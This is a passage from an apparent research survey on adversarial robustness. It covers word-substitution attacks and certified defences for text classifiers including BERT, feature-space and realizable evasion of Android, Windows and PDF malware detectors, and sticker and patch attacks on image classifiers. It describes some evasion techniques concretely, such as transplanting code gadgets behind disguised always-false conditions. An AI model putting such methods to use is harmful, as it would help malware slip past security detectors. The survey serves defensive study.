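The best interval-trained model reached 74.2% certified accuracy on 1,000 test reviews. An attack with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly mutates and combines them, reduced the model's accuracy to 75.0%, so its true robust accuracy is between 74.2% and 75.0%. A model trained on random substitutions scored 35.2% under the same attack, but only 0.3% of its reviews could be certified. The interval-trained model's certificates took 5 seconds to compute, while the genetic attack took over three hours. Interval training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% with normal training to 81%.

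Huang and colleagues chose a problem small enough to check exhaustively. They used single sentences from film reviews and allowed up to three changes, either synonym substitutions or typing errors that hit a neighbouring key. Each sentence had at most 5,136 variants with synonyms and 1.4 million with typing errors.

| Training | Changes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy over all variants |
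|---|---|---|---|---|
| on attacks | synonyms | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| on intervals | synonyms | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| on attacks | typing errors | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| on intervals | typing errors | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

HotFlip, the attack in this experiment, uses gradients to choose real substitutions, so every failure it finds is genuine. But it missed most of the failures that typing errors cause in the model trained against it. Interval training covers the whole region, including points that match no text, and produced a far more robust model. With synonyms, the two kinds of training differ by only 2 percentage points. Covering a relaxed space therefore helped much more where the attacker had more options than the search could explore.

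These networks were small, and the method does not extend easily to deeper ones. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable interval result for BERT, a widely used language model, because the bounds widen exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews.

Randomized smoothing needs no bounds on the network's layers. *CluCERT* (2025) applies it to large language models by masking random words, filling the gaps with words of similar meaning, and returning the label that the model gives most often over many such versions. The samples are all text, so the method has no geometric slack. However, the certificate covers only this averaged classifier, and it has a small chance of being wrong because smoothing methods estimate the averages from samples.

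Recent work on certificates has mostly changed the bounds without changing the attacker. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) and *S-GBT* (2026) still let the attacker replace each word with one of its k nearest neighbours in an embedding space.

### Training inside the hull

A defender who gives up the certificate can search the hull directly. Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, write each perturbed word as a weighted average of the embeddings v(s₁) to v(s_T) of the word and its synonyms:

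$$\hat v=\sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j\,v(s_j),\qquad w_j\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{T} w_j=1$$

A gradient search adjusts the weights on the candidate words to raise the loss, and the model then trains on the result. The search also penalizes the entropy of the weights, −Σ wⱼ log wⱼ, which is zero when all the weight is on one word and largest for an even blend. This penalty steers the attack away from blends and towards real substitutions.

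They compared this method with training on a ball and on a box. They tested two small networks on IMDB against the genetic attack and PWWS, a greedy attack that replaces the most influential words first.

| Training region | Network | Clean accuracy | Under genetic attack | Under greedy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | LSTM | 88.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| ball | LSTM | 84.6% | 20.1% | 11.7% |
| box | LSTM | 76.8% | 64.7% | 59.6% |
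| hull | LSTM | 82.5% | 79.0% | 77.1% |
| none | CNN | 87.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| ball | CNN | 84.5% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| box | CNN | 81.0% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| hull | CNN | 81.7% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

The order is what containment and slack would suggest. The ball leaves out some substitutions and protects least, while training on the box lowers the LSTM's clean accuracy by almost 12 points. But the methods differ in more than the shape of the region, because training on the box minimizes interval bounds through the whole network, whereas the other two methods use gradient attacks.

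The experiment with the entropy penalty isolates the effect of slack better, because only the penalty changes. The CNN's accuracy under the greedy attack rose from 61.6% without the penalty to 75.7% with the penalty at the strength Dong and colleagues used for their main results. Under the genetic attack, the gain was only about 3 points, and a still stronger penalty reduced accuracy. Dong and colleagues suggest that a search held too close to real words fails to find attacks strong enough to train on.

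Much of the protection may come from the embeddings. Dong and colleagues took the embeddings from a model trained on the hull, froze them, and trained a new LSTM on them in the ordinary way. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 73.4%, compared with 7.9% for an LSTM using standard embeddings. Hull training updates a word and all its synonyms together, so it can change the embeddings until a real substitution hardly affects the model.

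*Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) combined random blends from the hull with a gradient search in training. At prediction time, the model also blends each input word with its synonyms and averages its predictions over 16 such versions of the text. An LSTM trained this way on IMDB scored 88.2% on clean reviews and 77.2% under the genetic attack. Replacing words with random real synonyms, in both training and prediction, gave only 8.1% under the attack.

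Zhou and colleagues found that a hull of the original word's synonyms was too small for a model that blends each input word with its synonyms. If an attacker replaces "good" with "fine", the model blends "fine" with the synonyms of "fine", and some of those blends lie outside the hull for "good". They therefore trained on a larger hull that also includes synonyms of synonyms. In a separate test, removing this extension lowered accuracy under the genetic attack from 75.4% to 30.4%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The larger hull describes the attacker's choices less tightly, but it is needed to cover the blends the model produces.

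### Training on a ball

All the hull methods assume that the defender knows the attacker's synonym list, whereas training on a ball needs no list. *FreeLB* (2019) introduced a popular version of ball training that adds gradient-guided perturbations to word embeddings, though it was meant to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not to stop attackers. In *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), Li, Xu and colleagues tested it and ten other defences against real substitutions. They fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles into four topics, and gave the attackers and defenders synonym lists from different sets of embeddings. The attack below is TextFooler, a greedy method limited here to replacing at most 30% of the words.

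| Training | Clean accuracy | Attacked, different lists | Attacked, shared list |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 94.5% | 19.1% | n/a |
| hull, Dong and colleagues | 92.3% | 28.2% | 39.0% |
| hull, Zhou and colleagues | 93.9% | 28.7% | 44.9% |
| ball, FreeLB | 94.7% | 31.6% | n/a |
| larger ball, FreeLB++ | 95.1% | 51.5% | n/a |

The hull methods lost 11 to 16 points when the attacker used a different synonym list from the defender's. A hull contains every substitution on the defender's list, but not necessarily those on the attacker's. FreeLB++, the variant that Li and colleagues propose, doesn't use a synonym list, and it beat both hull methods even when they were built with the attacker's list.

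The size of the ball made a large difference. FreeLB++ removes the cap on the perturbation and lets the search take up to 30 steps, so it can move much further. In another experiment by Li and colleagues, training with a radius of 0.01 gave 21.8% under TextFooler, hardly better than normal training, while a radius of 0.1 gave 43.6%. Robustness fell again if the search took too many steps, and they suggest that the perturbed inputs then no longer resemble the originals. The larger ball didn't help against every attack. On the news articles, FreeLB++ scored 41.8% against an attack that uses BERT to generate replacement words, slightly below FreeLB's 43.9%.

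Li and colleagues also show how a defence can look stronger than it is. One smoothing method scored 31.8% under TextFooler when it averaged the scores from its randomized copies, but 78.6% when the copies voted. Voting hides the small changes in score that guide attacks of this kind, so they fail more often. Li and colleagues warn that much of the gain may reflect a lack of good attacks on voting systems.

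Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, reached a less favourable conclusion about embedding perturbations. They trained BERT to classify film reviews and attacked it with four substitution methods. The success rate below is the share of test reviews on which an attack succeeded, averaged over the four methods, so a lower rate means a more robust model.

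| Training on IMDB | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 63.8% | 93.49% | 79 min |
| embedding perturbations | 66.2% | 93.80% | 158 min |
| real substitutions (A2T) | 59.5% | 92.59% | 1,601 min |
| real substitutions (BERT-Attack) | 52.6% | 92.63% | 1,495 min |
| reviews translated and back | 41.6% | 93.44% | 211 min |

Training on embeddings took about a tenth as long as training on real substitutions and gave the best clean accuracy, but it made the model slightly easier to attack on average. The effect varied widely between attacks, with the success rate falling from 59.5% to 43.0% for one and rising from 80.6% to 94.7% for TextFooler. On a second set of shorter reviews, the average success rate fell slightly, from 62.0% to 60.5%.

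The size of the ball may explain the disagreement with Li and colleagues. Altinisik and colleagues capped the perturbation at 0.003 and used three search steps. That cap resembles the small radius that achieved little for Li and colleagues, though the two groups may not measure size on the same scale. The experiment shows that better clean accuracy is no evidence of better robustness, but it doesn't show that ball training in general fails to transfer to real text. Translating reviews into another language and back, which involved no adversarial search, worked best on IMDB and took little more time than the embedding method.

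### The embedding gap

A synonym list cannot cover attacks that rewrite whole sentences. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) consider a chatbot that must disclose that it is a machine when a user asks. Users can phrase the question in almost any way, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am I speaking with a person?". The researchers represent each sentence by a single vector and try to prove that the classifier recognizes the question at every point in a region around that vector.

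Most points in a region of embedding space are not the embedding of any sentence and cannot be turned back into text. Casadio and colleagues call this mismatch between regions and meanings the embedding gap. A verifier may prove that a small ball is safe even though the only sentence in it is the one at its centre. The proof is valid but covers almost none of the text users might type.

The gap can also cause an error in the other direction. Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a user's question about whether the chatbot was human, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If its embedding falls inside the verified region, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

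They therefore propose three measures. Verifiability is the share of regions that the verifier can prove safe. Generalisability is how well those regions capture new sentences with the same meaning, which they estimate by generating altered versions of known sentences. Embedding error measures whether the regions also contain sentences from another class. With plain balls, the first two conflict, because a smaller ball is easier to verify but contains fewer sentences.

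Their remedy is to generate variants of each sentence by changing characters, words or the whole phrasing, embed them all, and enclose the resulting points in a box. Computing the convex hull of these points is infeasible in so many dimensions, so they rotate the box to fit the points more closely. These regions were more verifiable and more generalisable than balls. After comparing volumes, they attribute the improvement partly to the regions' size and partly to their shape. Adversarial training inside the regions helped further, especially when the variants came from a model that rewrites whole sentences.

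This approach narrows the gap, but the test of generalisability depends on the program that generates the variants. An attacker may word sentences differently from that program, which is also a limitation of the verification competition's boxes around reworded sentences.

### Synonym lists and meaning

Even for single words, a synonym list only approximates the set of changes that preserve meaning. Software usually builds the list from a dictionary, nearby embeddings or a language model's suggestions. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements made in news articles by PWWS, a greedy attack that takes synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. Only about 20% were synonyms in the sense the sentence required. Another 75% were synonyms in some other sense, as when "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it".

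The other sources did worse by this standard. Chiang and Lee found that a word's 30 nearest neighbors in an embedding space designed to bring synonyms together included, on average, 0.22 synonyms in the right sense and 1.01 in a wrong one. About 27 of the 30 were not synonyms, antonyms or other forms of the same word. BERT's suggestions contained even fewer synonyms.

A replacement can fail this test and still leave a review clearly positive or negative, which is all that matters for sentiment classification. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to judge the sentiment of reviews, using successful attacks from nine methods. The participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the original reviews but only 71.86% of the altered ones. The error rate was therefore about 17 percentage points higher for the altered reviews, and the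 remaining 11 points of error would be expected on unaltered text.

For BAE and CLARE, which take their replacements from language models, people agreed with the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than guessing. Agreement was 85.9% for TextFooler and 84.2% for a faster version of the genetic attack, neither significantly different from the result for unaltered reviews. TextFooler draws on the same kind of embedding neighbours that Chiang and Lee criticized, but it filters them for similarity, and a substitution can change a review's meaning without changing its label.

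These results affect how to interpret robust accuracy. If a swap actually turns a positive review into a negative one, a model that changes its answer is right, but the test counts the change as a failure. Training against such swaps teaches the model to ignore words that carry meaning. The certificates of Jia and colleagues are less exposed to this problem than most, because their word lists come from the genetic attack and are filtered with a language model at test time.

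Dyrmishi and colleagues also found that people recognized 60.3% of the altered texts as the work of a computer. They argue that such attacks pose little threat, because spam and fake news must convince a reader after passing the filter. But the threat depends on the attacker's goal, since a clumsily worded abusive comment may get past an automatic moderator even if it persuades no one.

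## Feature-vector attacks on malware and botnet detectors

Most malware detectors judge a file by a list of its features. The list is much easier to attack than the file, because a careless change to the file may stop the program from running. In this field, the relaxed space is the set of possible lists, called feature space, and the real input space is the set of actual files, called problem space. Some recent work, such as *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), still tests defences only in feature space, partly because experiments there are easier to control.

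### Why a feature vector may match no file

DREBIN, a standard detector for Android apps, represents each app as a vector of 0s and 1s that record whether the app contains particular items, such as permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions. In a 2025 competition, these vectors had 1,461,078 entries. A feature-space attack flips some of the entries. To turn a 0 into a 1 in a real app, the attacker must add the matching code or declaration, and to turn a 1 into a 0, they must remove something the malware may need. The vector omits most of the program, so an attacker cannot reconstruct a file from an altered one. The extraction step also has no gradient that an attacker could use to choose which part of the file to change. *Tarallo* (2025) describes the same problem for Windows detectors that record the sequence of system calls a program makes.

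Features also constrain one another. A botnet is a network of hijacked computers, and a detector may look for one using the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. These must satisfy

$$\text{total bytes} = \text{connections} \times \text{bytes per connection}$$

Suppose an infected computer opens 10 connections of 500 bytes each, and a detector's three features are the number of connections, the bytes per connection and the total bytes. A gradient attack might raise the total from 5,000 to 5,200 without changing the other two features, but no traffic can have those three values. The attacker could reach the same total by sending 520 bytes per connection. That also changes a second feature, which might make the detector more likely to flag the traffic.

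Limiting the size of the change works well for images but poorly for software. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that an attacker can insert any number of instructions that do nothing, while removing a single JavaScript tag may disable the malware. A ball around a feature vector therefore has slack, because it includes small changes that break the program, and lacks containment, because it leaves out large changes that keep the program working.

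### Building a working app from a feature attack

Pierazzi and colleagues also built an attack on Android detectors that meets their four conditions for a real attack. It copies pieces of code, called gadgets, from benign apps into malware. The attack only adds code, and it puts each gadget behind a condition that is always false, so the gadget never runs and can't interfere with the malware. Cleaning tools normally delete code that never runs, so the attack disguises the condition to keep them from detecting that it is always false. The gadgets look plausible because they come from real apps. The attack also rejects any gadget that adds more than one permission, or a permission that Android lists as dangerous.

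A gadget usually brings more features than the attacker wanted. If x is the original feature vector and δ* the change found by the feature-space attack, the finished app has the features

$$x + \delta^{*} + \eta$$

where η contains these extra features, called side effects. They may lower or raise the malware score. If δ* is the strongest change allowed in feature space, the real attack can at best equal it. If δ* only just fools the detector, the side effects may undo the attack or strengthen it. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore inserted each gadget into a nearly empty app, recorded all the features it added, and chose gadgets by their total effect on the score.

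They tested the attack on DREBIN and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker must change more features. The attack got every malware app on which the transplant software ran without errors past both detectors, usually within minutes. Sec-SVM forced the attacker to add more features, so it was more robust by the usual feature-space measure, but the attacker could keep adding code until the app passed.

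Other real attacks need much smaller changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that changing a few bytes in a file can mislead the neural network that Gmail's malware scanning partly relies on to identify file types.

### Training on unrealistic attacks

Realizable attacks are slow to generate, so a defender would prefer to train on feature-space attacks if they gave the same protection. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. In botnet detection, Windows malware detection and text classification, they trained one model on attacks they call unrealistic and another on the same number of realistic ones, then attacked both with the realistic attack.

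For botnets, the unrealistic attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves the features in the direction that most helps the attacker. The realistic attack, FENCE, also follows the gradient, but when it changes one feature, it adjusts related features to keep them consistent. All of the FENCE examples satisfied the known constraints on network traffic, and none of the PGD examples did. But FENCE still works in feature space. Dyrmishi and colleagues infer from its design that real traffic could produce its examples, and they knew of no botnet attack that alters the traffic itself.

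For malware, the researchers used AIMED, which changes Windows programs, runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work, and evolves the versions that come closest to evading the detector. AIMED averaged 45.3 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for PGD. The researchers also trained on examples from MoEvA2, an evolutionary search in feature space, with and without constraints on the features.

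In the text experiment, the realistic attack was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and the unrealistic one was DeepWordBug, which misspells them (e.g. "pKorly" for "poorly"). A proofreading tool caught 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.31% of the synonym attacks. But anyone can send misspelled text, so both attacks are realizable in the sense used here. The experiment shows whether training on one kind of realizable attack protects against another, but it provides little evidence about transfer between spaces.

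The table shows robust accuracy under the realistic attack. Neris, Rbot and Virut are botnets. The malware row uses PGD as the unrealistic attack.

| Task | No hardening | Trained on unrealistic attack | Trained on realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Rbot | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
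| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.20% | 43.21% |
| News topics | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |

Adversarial training with PGD protected the botnet detectors completely, and reduced their performance on ordinary traffic less than training with FENCE did. The Neris result is the most convincing, because the detector failed on every attack before adversarial training and performed very well on ordinary traffic. The Rbot detector was weak even without an attack. It scored a random botnet example higher than a random normal one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

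For malware, training on PGD examples raised robustness by 0.58 percentage points, while training on examples from either version of MoEvA2 slightly reduced it. In the text experiment, training on misspellings raised robustness by between an eighth and a third as much as training on synonym swaps did. Against PWWS, a synonym attack that neither model had trained on, it raised robustness by between a third and just over half as much.

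Dyrmishi and colleagues extended the misspelling training from 5 passes over the data to 20, and raised the number of unrealistic malware examples from 1,500 to 6,000. Neither change brought the models close to the robustness that realistic training had given with the smaller number of passes or examples. They conclude that if unrealistic examples bring no improvement on a small scale, they never will. That is too strong for the malware case, because the extra examples came from the same weak attacks and the result may not hold for training on stronger ones.

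### Direction and aggressiveness

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences mainly with two measures. The first compares the directions in which the attacks move the same example. If the realistic attack moves it by the vector r and the unrealistic attack by u, their cosine similarity is

$$\cos(r,u)=\frac{r\cdot u}{\lVert r\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

This is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The second measure, which they call aggressiveness, is how far an attack moves an example x to reach the adversarial version x̂:

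$$\text{aggressiveness}=\frac{D(x,\hat x)}{D(x,x^{nn})}$$

Here D is the straight-line distance, and xⁿⁿ is the nearest original example that the model correctly places in the attacker's target class. A malware file with an aggressiveness of 1 has therefore moved as far as the distance to the nearest such benign file.

They argue that unrealistic examples help when both measures are similar to those of the realistic attack. The last column below is the gain from unrealistic training divided by the gain from realistic training, calculated from the robust accuracies above.

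| Task | Cosine similarity | Aggressiveness, unrealistic | Aggressiveness, realistic | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | 100% |
| Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 100% |
| Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 100% |
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 31% |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | 3% |

The explanation fits the malware result but fits the other rows poorly. On film reviews, the two attacks had almost the same direction and aggressiveness, yet misspellings gave less than a third of the protection. On Neris, the directions were no closer and FENCE moved examples about four times as far as PGD, yet the protection was complete. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the synonym attacks spread over a wider region than the misspellings. That may explain the text results, but it is a third factor, separate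 from direction and aggressiveness. The text similarities may also be high simply because they come from the model's last hidden layer, where any successful attack has to move an example towards the other class.

Containment may explain the botnet result better. In training, PGD and FENCE had the same limit on the total change, an L2 (straight-line) distance of 12. If FENCE keeps to that limit in the test, every change it can make lies inside the ball that PGD searches, so a detector with no failures in that ball would also withstand FENCE. PGD training doesn't guarantee that there are no failures, but it is meant to reduce them. Both attacks also relied most on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from port 443, which probably helped because training had one main weakness to correct.

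PGD's low aggressiveness is consistent with this. Dyrmishi and colleagues stopped PGD as soon as it fooled the detector, which takes only a small change if the detector is fragile. As training makes the detector more robust, PGD needs larger changes to fool it, up to the limit of 12. The examples that the detector met later in training may therefore be much more aggressive than those that fool a fragile detector.

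The malware experiment varies several things at once. AIMED's average aggressiveness was about 2,000 times that of PGD, so its examples were generally far outside the region that the unrealistic attacks explored. That average may be misleading. The published standard deviations are 0 for AIMED and 629.34 for constrained MoEvA2, whose mean is 0.02. Aggressiveness is a distance and can't be negative, so a mean that small over a few thousand files rules out such a large spread. If the two standard deviations are swapped, a few extreme files may account for much of AIMED's average.

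The malware detector was also a random forest, a collection of decision trees, and so had no gradient for PGD to follow. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on the same files and ran PGD against that. An example that fools the network may not fool the forest, and a forest learns little from examples it already classifies correctly. PGD may therefore have failed partly because its examples transferred poorly from the network to the forest. The hardening methods also differed: the botnet detectors received new attacks throughout training, while the forest received a single fixed batch.

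MoEvA2 doesn't need gradients, so it helps separate some of these factors. All of its constrained examples satisfied the known rules for Windows files, compared with 2% of the unconstrained ones, but robust accuracy was almost the same at 75.75% and 75.35%. Satisfying the constraints was therefore not enough to make the attack effective. Both versions still made tiny changes, mostly to features that count how often each byte value occurs, while AIMED also changed features that record which system functions the program imports. A fairer test would let a feature-space attack make changes as large as AIMED's and run it directly against the forest. Without such a test, we can't conclude that these weak attacks failed because they were unrealistic.

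### Conserved features in PDF malware

Tong and colleagues came closer to that test with detectors for malicious PDF files. Their feature-space attack ran against the detector itself and had no fixed limit on distance. Starting from a malicious vector x_M, it looked for a vector x that minimized

$$f(x)+\lambda\,\lVert x-x_M\rVert^2$$

where f is the malware score and λ sets the penalty for moving away from x_M. They added the resulting vectors to the training data, retrained the detector and repeated the process. For comparison, they did the same with EvadeML, a realizable attack that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a PDF and checks in an isolated environment that the file is still malicious.

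Two of the detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, use the file's structure, recording which paths lead from its root to its objects. The third, PDFRate, uses contents and metadata, such as keyword counts and file size. Tong and colleagues tested two versions of PDFRate, one with its usual numerical features and one that records only whether each feature is zero. The table gives the share of 100 malicious test files for which EvadeML failed to evade each detector.

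| Detector | Original | Feature-space training | With conserved features | EvadeML training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate, numerical | 2% | 100% | n/a | 96% |
| PDFRate, binary | 100% | 100% | 100% | not needed |

Feature-space training worked as well as training on the real attack for PDFRate, but left 30% to 38% of files able to evade the structural detectors. Tong and colleagues traced the problem to "conserved features", which an attacker can't change individually without breaking the malware. One example is the path to a script that runs when the user opens the file. Without a constraint, the feature-space attack can delete this path and produce a vector that no working malware has. The detector then learns to flag files that lack the script, which may include harmless ones.

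Tong and colleagues identified 8 conserved features among the 6,087 in SL2013 and 7 among the 961 in Hidost, and barred the attack from changing them. This small restriction raised robustness by 25 and 30 percentage points, and also improved performance on ordinary files. Constraints had made no difference for MoEvA2, perhaps because its changes were too small to matter either way. The choice of protected features also matters. When they protected only the features that involve JavaScript, robustness rose to 100% for SL2013 but was only 53% for Hidost, lower than with no features protected.

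Feature-space training also did better against other attacks. MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, evaded most of the EvadeML-trained detectors every time, but never evaded those trained with conserved features. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the MalGAN examples weren't built as PDF files. They were counted as realizable because an attacker could add the corresponding objects.

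Tong and colleagues built files for another attack, which rewrites names such as "/JavaScript" as numerical codes so that PDFRate's feature extractor doesn't recognize them. The numerical version of PDFRate caught only 30% of these files after EvadeML training, but all of them after feature-space training. The binary version, trained with conserved features, caught 98%, even though the attack hides the features that the training had treated as fixed. The relaxed space therefore didn't contain this attack, but the detector withstood it anyway. Tong and colleagues found this surprising, and leave open how much the choice of conserved features matters. Training on a broad relaxed space can evidently protect against some attacks outside it, while training on a single realizable attack may protect against few others.

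### Ranking detectors

The 2025 Android competition allows a comparison of feature-space and problem-space attacks as tests of malware detectors. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) reports results for several detectors under both kinds of attack, each limited to 100 changed features. The table shows the share of malware detected.

| Detector | No attack | Feature-space attack | Problem-space attack |
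|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 5.4% | 11.7% |
| SVM-CB | 75.4% | 2.3% | 4.9% |
| C-PCT | about 59% | 0.2% | 35.8% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0% | 3.8% |

The best and worst detectors are the same in both tests, but C-PCT moves from fourth place to second. The detection rates differ much more than the ranking. The feature-space results alone would suggest that DeepTrust, the winning entry, misses four in five attacked files, but it detected almost as many files under the real attack as with no attack.

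However, the attacker in the feature-space test knew the features and could see the detector's scores, while the attacker in the problem-space test knew neither the model nor its features. DeepTrust passes each file through a sequence of neural networks, and an attacker modifying real files might evade it more often if they knew more about it. We therefore can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference in results comes from realizability.

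### New gadgets for the attacker

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) searches over feature vectors, which is faster than modifying real apps, but limits each step to a change that real code can make. Each step inserts a gadget, a piece of code that an attacker could transplant into an app. McFadden and colleagues calculate in advance which features each gadget adds, then let a program learn by trial and error which gadgets to insert. This removes most of the difference between the feature-space attack and a real one, provided that a gadget adds the same features to every app. Pierazzi and colleagues warn that side effects can differ from one program to another, so some of these attacks might still fail as real apps.

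McFadden and colleagues hardened seven Android detectors by training them on REPLICANT, and compared this with training on the greedy attack by Pierazzi and colleagues. Both attacks used the same gadgets and had full access to the detectors. After training on the greedy attack, 35.6% of malware apps still evaded detection using that attack, and 62.4% did using REPLICANT, averaged over the seven detectors. After training on REPLICANT, the rates were 16.3% for the greedy attack and 9.9% for REPLICANT. McFadden and colleagues attribute the difference to REPLICANT trying many combinations of gadgets as it learns, while the greedy attack keeps choosing from a small group.

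Even this protection depended on the gadgets used in training. REPLICANT succeeded on 8.7% of apps when the attacker and defender had the same half of the gadgets, but on 91.3% when the attacker gained access to the other half. As with synonym lists, the defence worked only against changes the defender had anticipated, even though every training example here was supposed to be realizable. The result is also worse than that of Tong and colleagues, whose feature-space attack could change almost any feature.

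Realizable examples can also be scarce. *Phantomware* (2026) notes that the search for working evasions may yield few or none, especially if the defender has little malware to start from. As McFadden and colleagues' detectors improved, the number of new evasions fell sharply after five rounds when the attacker's training was fixed, so they doubled the training every five rounds.

### Detectors that additions cannot fool

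If the attacker can only add features, a detector can rule out evasion without searching for attacks. It has to be monotone, which means that adding a feature never lowers the malware score. For a detector with score s, this condition is

$$x \le x' \ \Rightarrow\ s(x)\le s(x')$$

where x ≤ x′ means that x′ has every feature of x and possibly more. The lowest score over everything the attacker can reach is then the score of the original file. If the detector catches that file, it also catches every version with added features, however many the attacker adds. This is a certificate over a relaxed space with a great deal of slack, since most combinations of added features match no working app, but the slack does no harm because none of those combinations can lower the score. Side effects can't help the attacker either, as long as they only add features.

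*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) takes this approach, and argues that general defences protect only against small changes, an unrealistic limit to assume for malware. *More Is Never Less* (2026) applies monotone detectors to DREBIN's features. The drawback is that a monotone detector can't treat any feature as a sign that an app is harmless, because an attacker could add that feature to malware. The certificate also doesn't cover attacks that remove or hide features, as EvadeML does when it deletes objects from a PDF.

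## Pixel perturbations and physical attacks on image classifiers

An attacker who can edit an image file can set each pixel separately, so every point in a small region of pixel space is a valid image. Someone trying to fool a car's camera has to change the scene instead, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign. Most defences for image classifiers assume that the attacker can edit the file.

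### Norm balls and stickers

These defences usually limit the attacker to a ball around the original image. If δ lists the changes to all the colour values, the three common measures of its size are

$$\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|,\qquad \|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i\delta_i^2},\qquad \|\delta\|_1=\textstyle\sum_i|\delta_i|$$

An L∞ limit caps the change to each value, while L2 and L1 limits cap the total in different ways.

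Early researchers defined adversarial examples as inputs with changes too small to see, and limiting the norm of the change was a simple way to express that. The changes within such a limit form a norm ball, which is also easy to search. Under an L∞ limit, the attack follows the sign of the gradient, and if a step leaves the ball, clipping each value brings it back. The successful defences, both certified and empirical, need a set of changes that a formula can describe, but many real-world attacks are virtually impossible to write down as equations, as Wong and Kolter (2020) point out in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*.

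A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three for each pixel. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common L∞ limit on the change to each value is 8/255, about 0.031. The table compares noise that changes every value by this amount with a sticker that changes 5% of the values by 0.5.

| Change | L∞ size | L2 size | L1 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| noise on every value | 0.031 | 12.2 | 4,722 |
| sticker on 5% of values | 0.5 | 43.4 | 3,763 |

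The sticker exceeds the per-value limit by a factor of 16, so it lies outside the L∞ ball and a search of the ball can miss it. Its L2 size is more than three times that of the noise, but its L1 size is smaller, so the choice of norm matters as much as the radius.

Enlarging the ball until it contains the sticker doesn't work well. An L∞ ball of radius 0.5 lets the attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart. An L2 ball of radius 43.4 also contains noise of about 28/255 on every value.

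### Training on rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested norm-based defences against three attacks that cover part of an image. In the first, a network distinguished ten people, and the attacker chose the pattern on eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the pixels. In the second, the attacker put small rectangular stickers on stop signs. The third used a square patch designed to work on many different images.

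The two defences were adversarial training on L∞ noise and randomized smoothing, which here adds noise to the pixels instead of masking words and can certify the result within an L2 ball. Against sufficiently strong eyeglass-frame attacks, the best adversarially trained model was less than 40% accurate, and its accuracy without an attack dropped from about 99% to below 70%. Smoothed models were less than 20% accurate even under relatively weak attacks.

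Both defences worked against perturbations inside their own norm balls. Under noise of 8/255, one noise-trained face model kept 73.6% accuracy, while the undefended model had 0%. A smoothed model kept 83% accuracy against L2 attacks of size 3. But if the frames change each value they cover by 0.5, the perturbation has an L2 norm of about 49, far outside either ball.

Wu and colleagues then trained on a different relaxed space, in which the attacker places one rectangle anywhere in the image. Their search slides a grey rectangle across the image, keeps the position that raises the loss most, and then uses a gradient attack to choose the pattern inside the rectangle. The table shows accuracy with the best settings they found for each defence and task.

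| Training | All signs, no attack | Stop signs, stickers | Faces, 5% patch | Faces, 10% patch | Faces, 20% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normal | 98.7% | 25% | 80.7% | 41.2% | 9.8% |
| L∞ noise | 97.0% | 42.5% | 48.3% | 34.4% | 23.5% |
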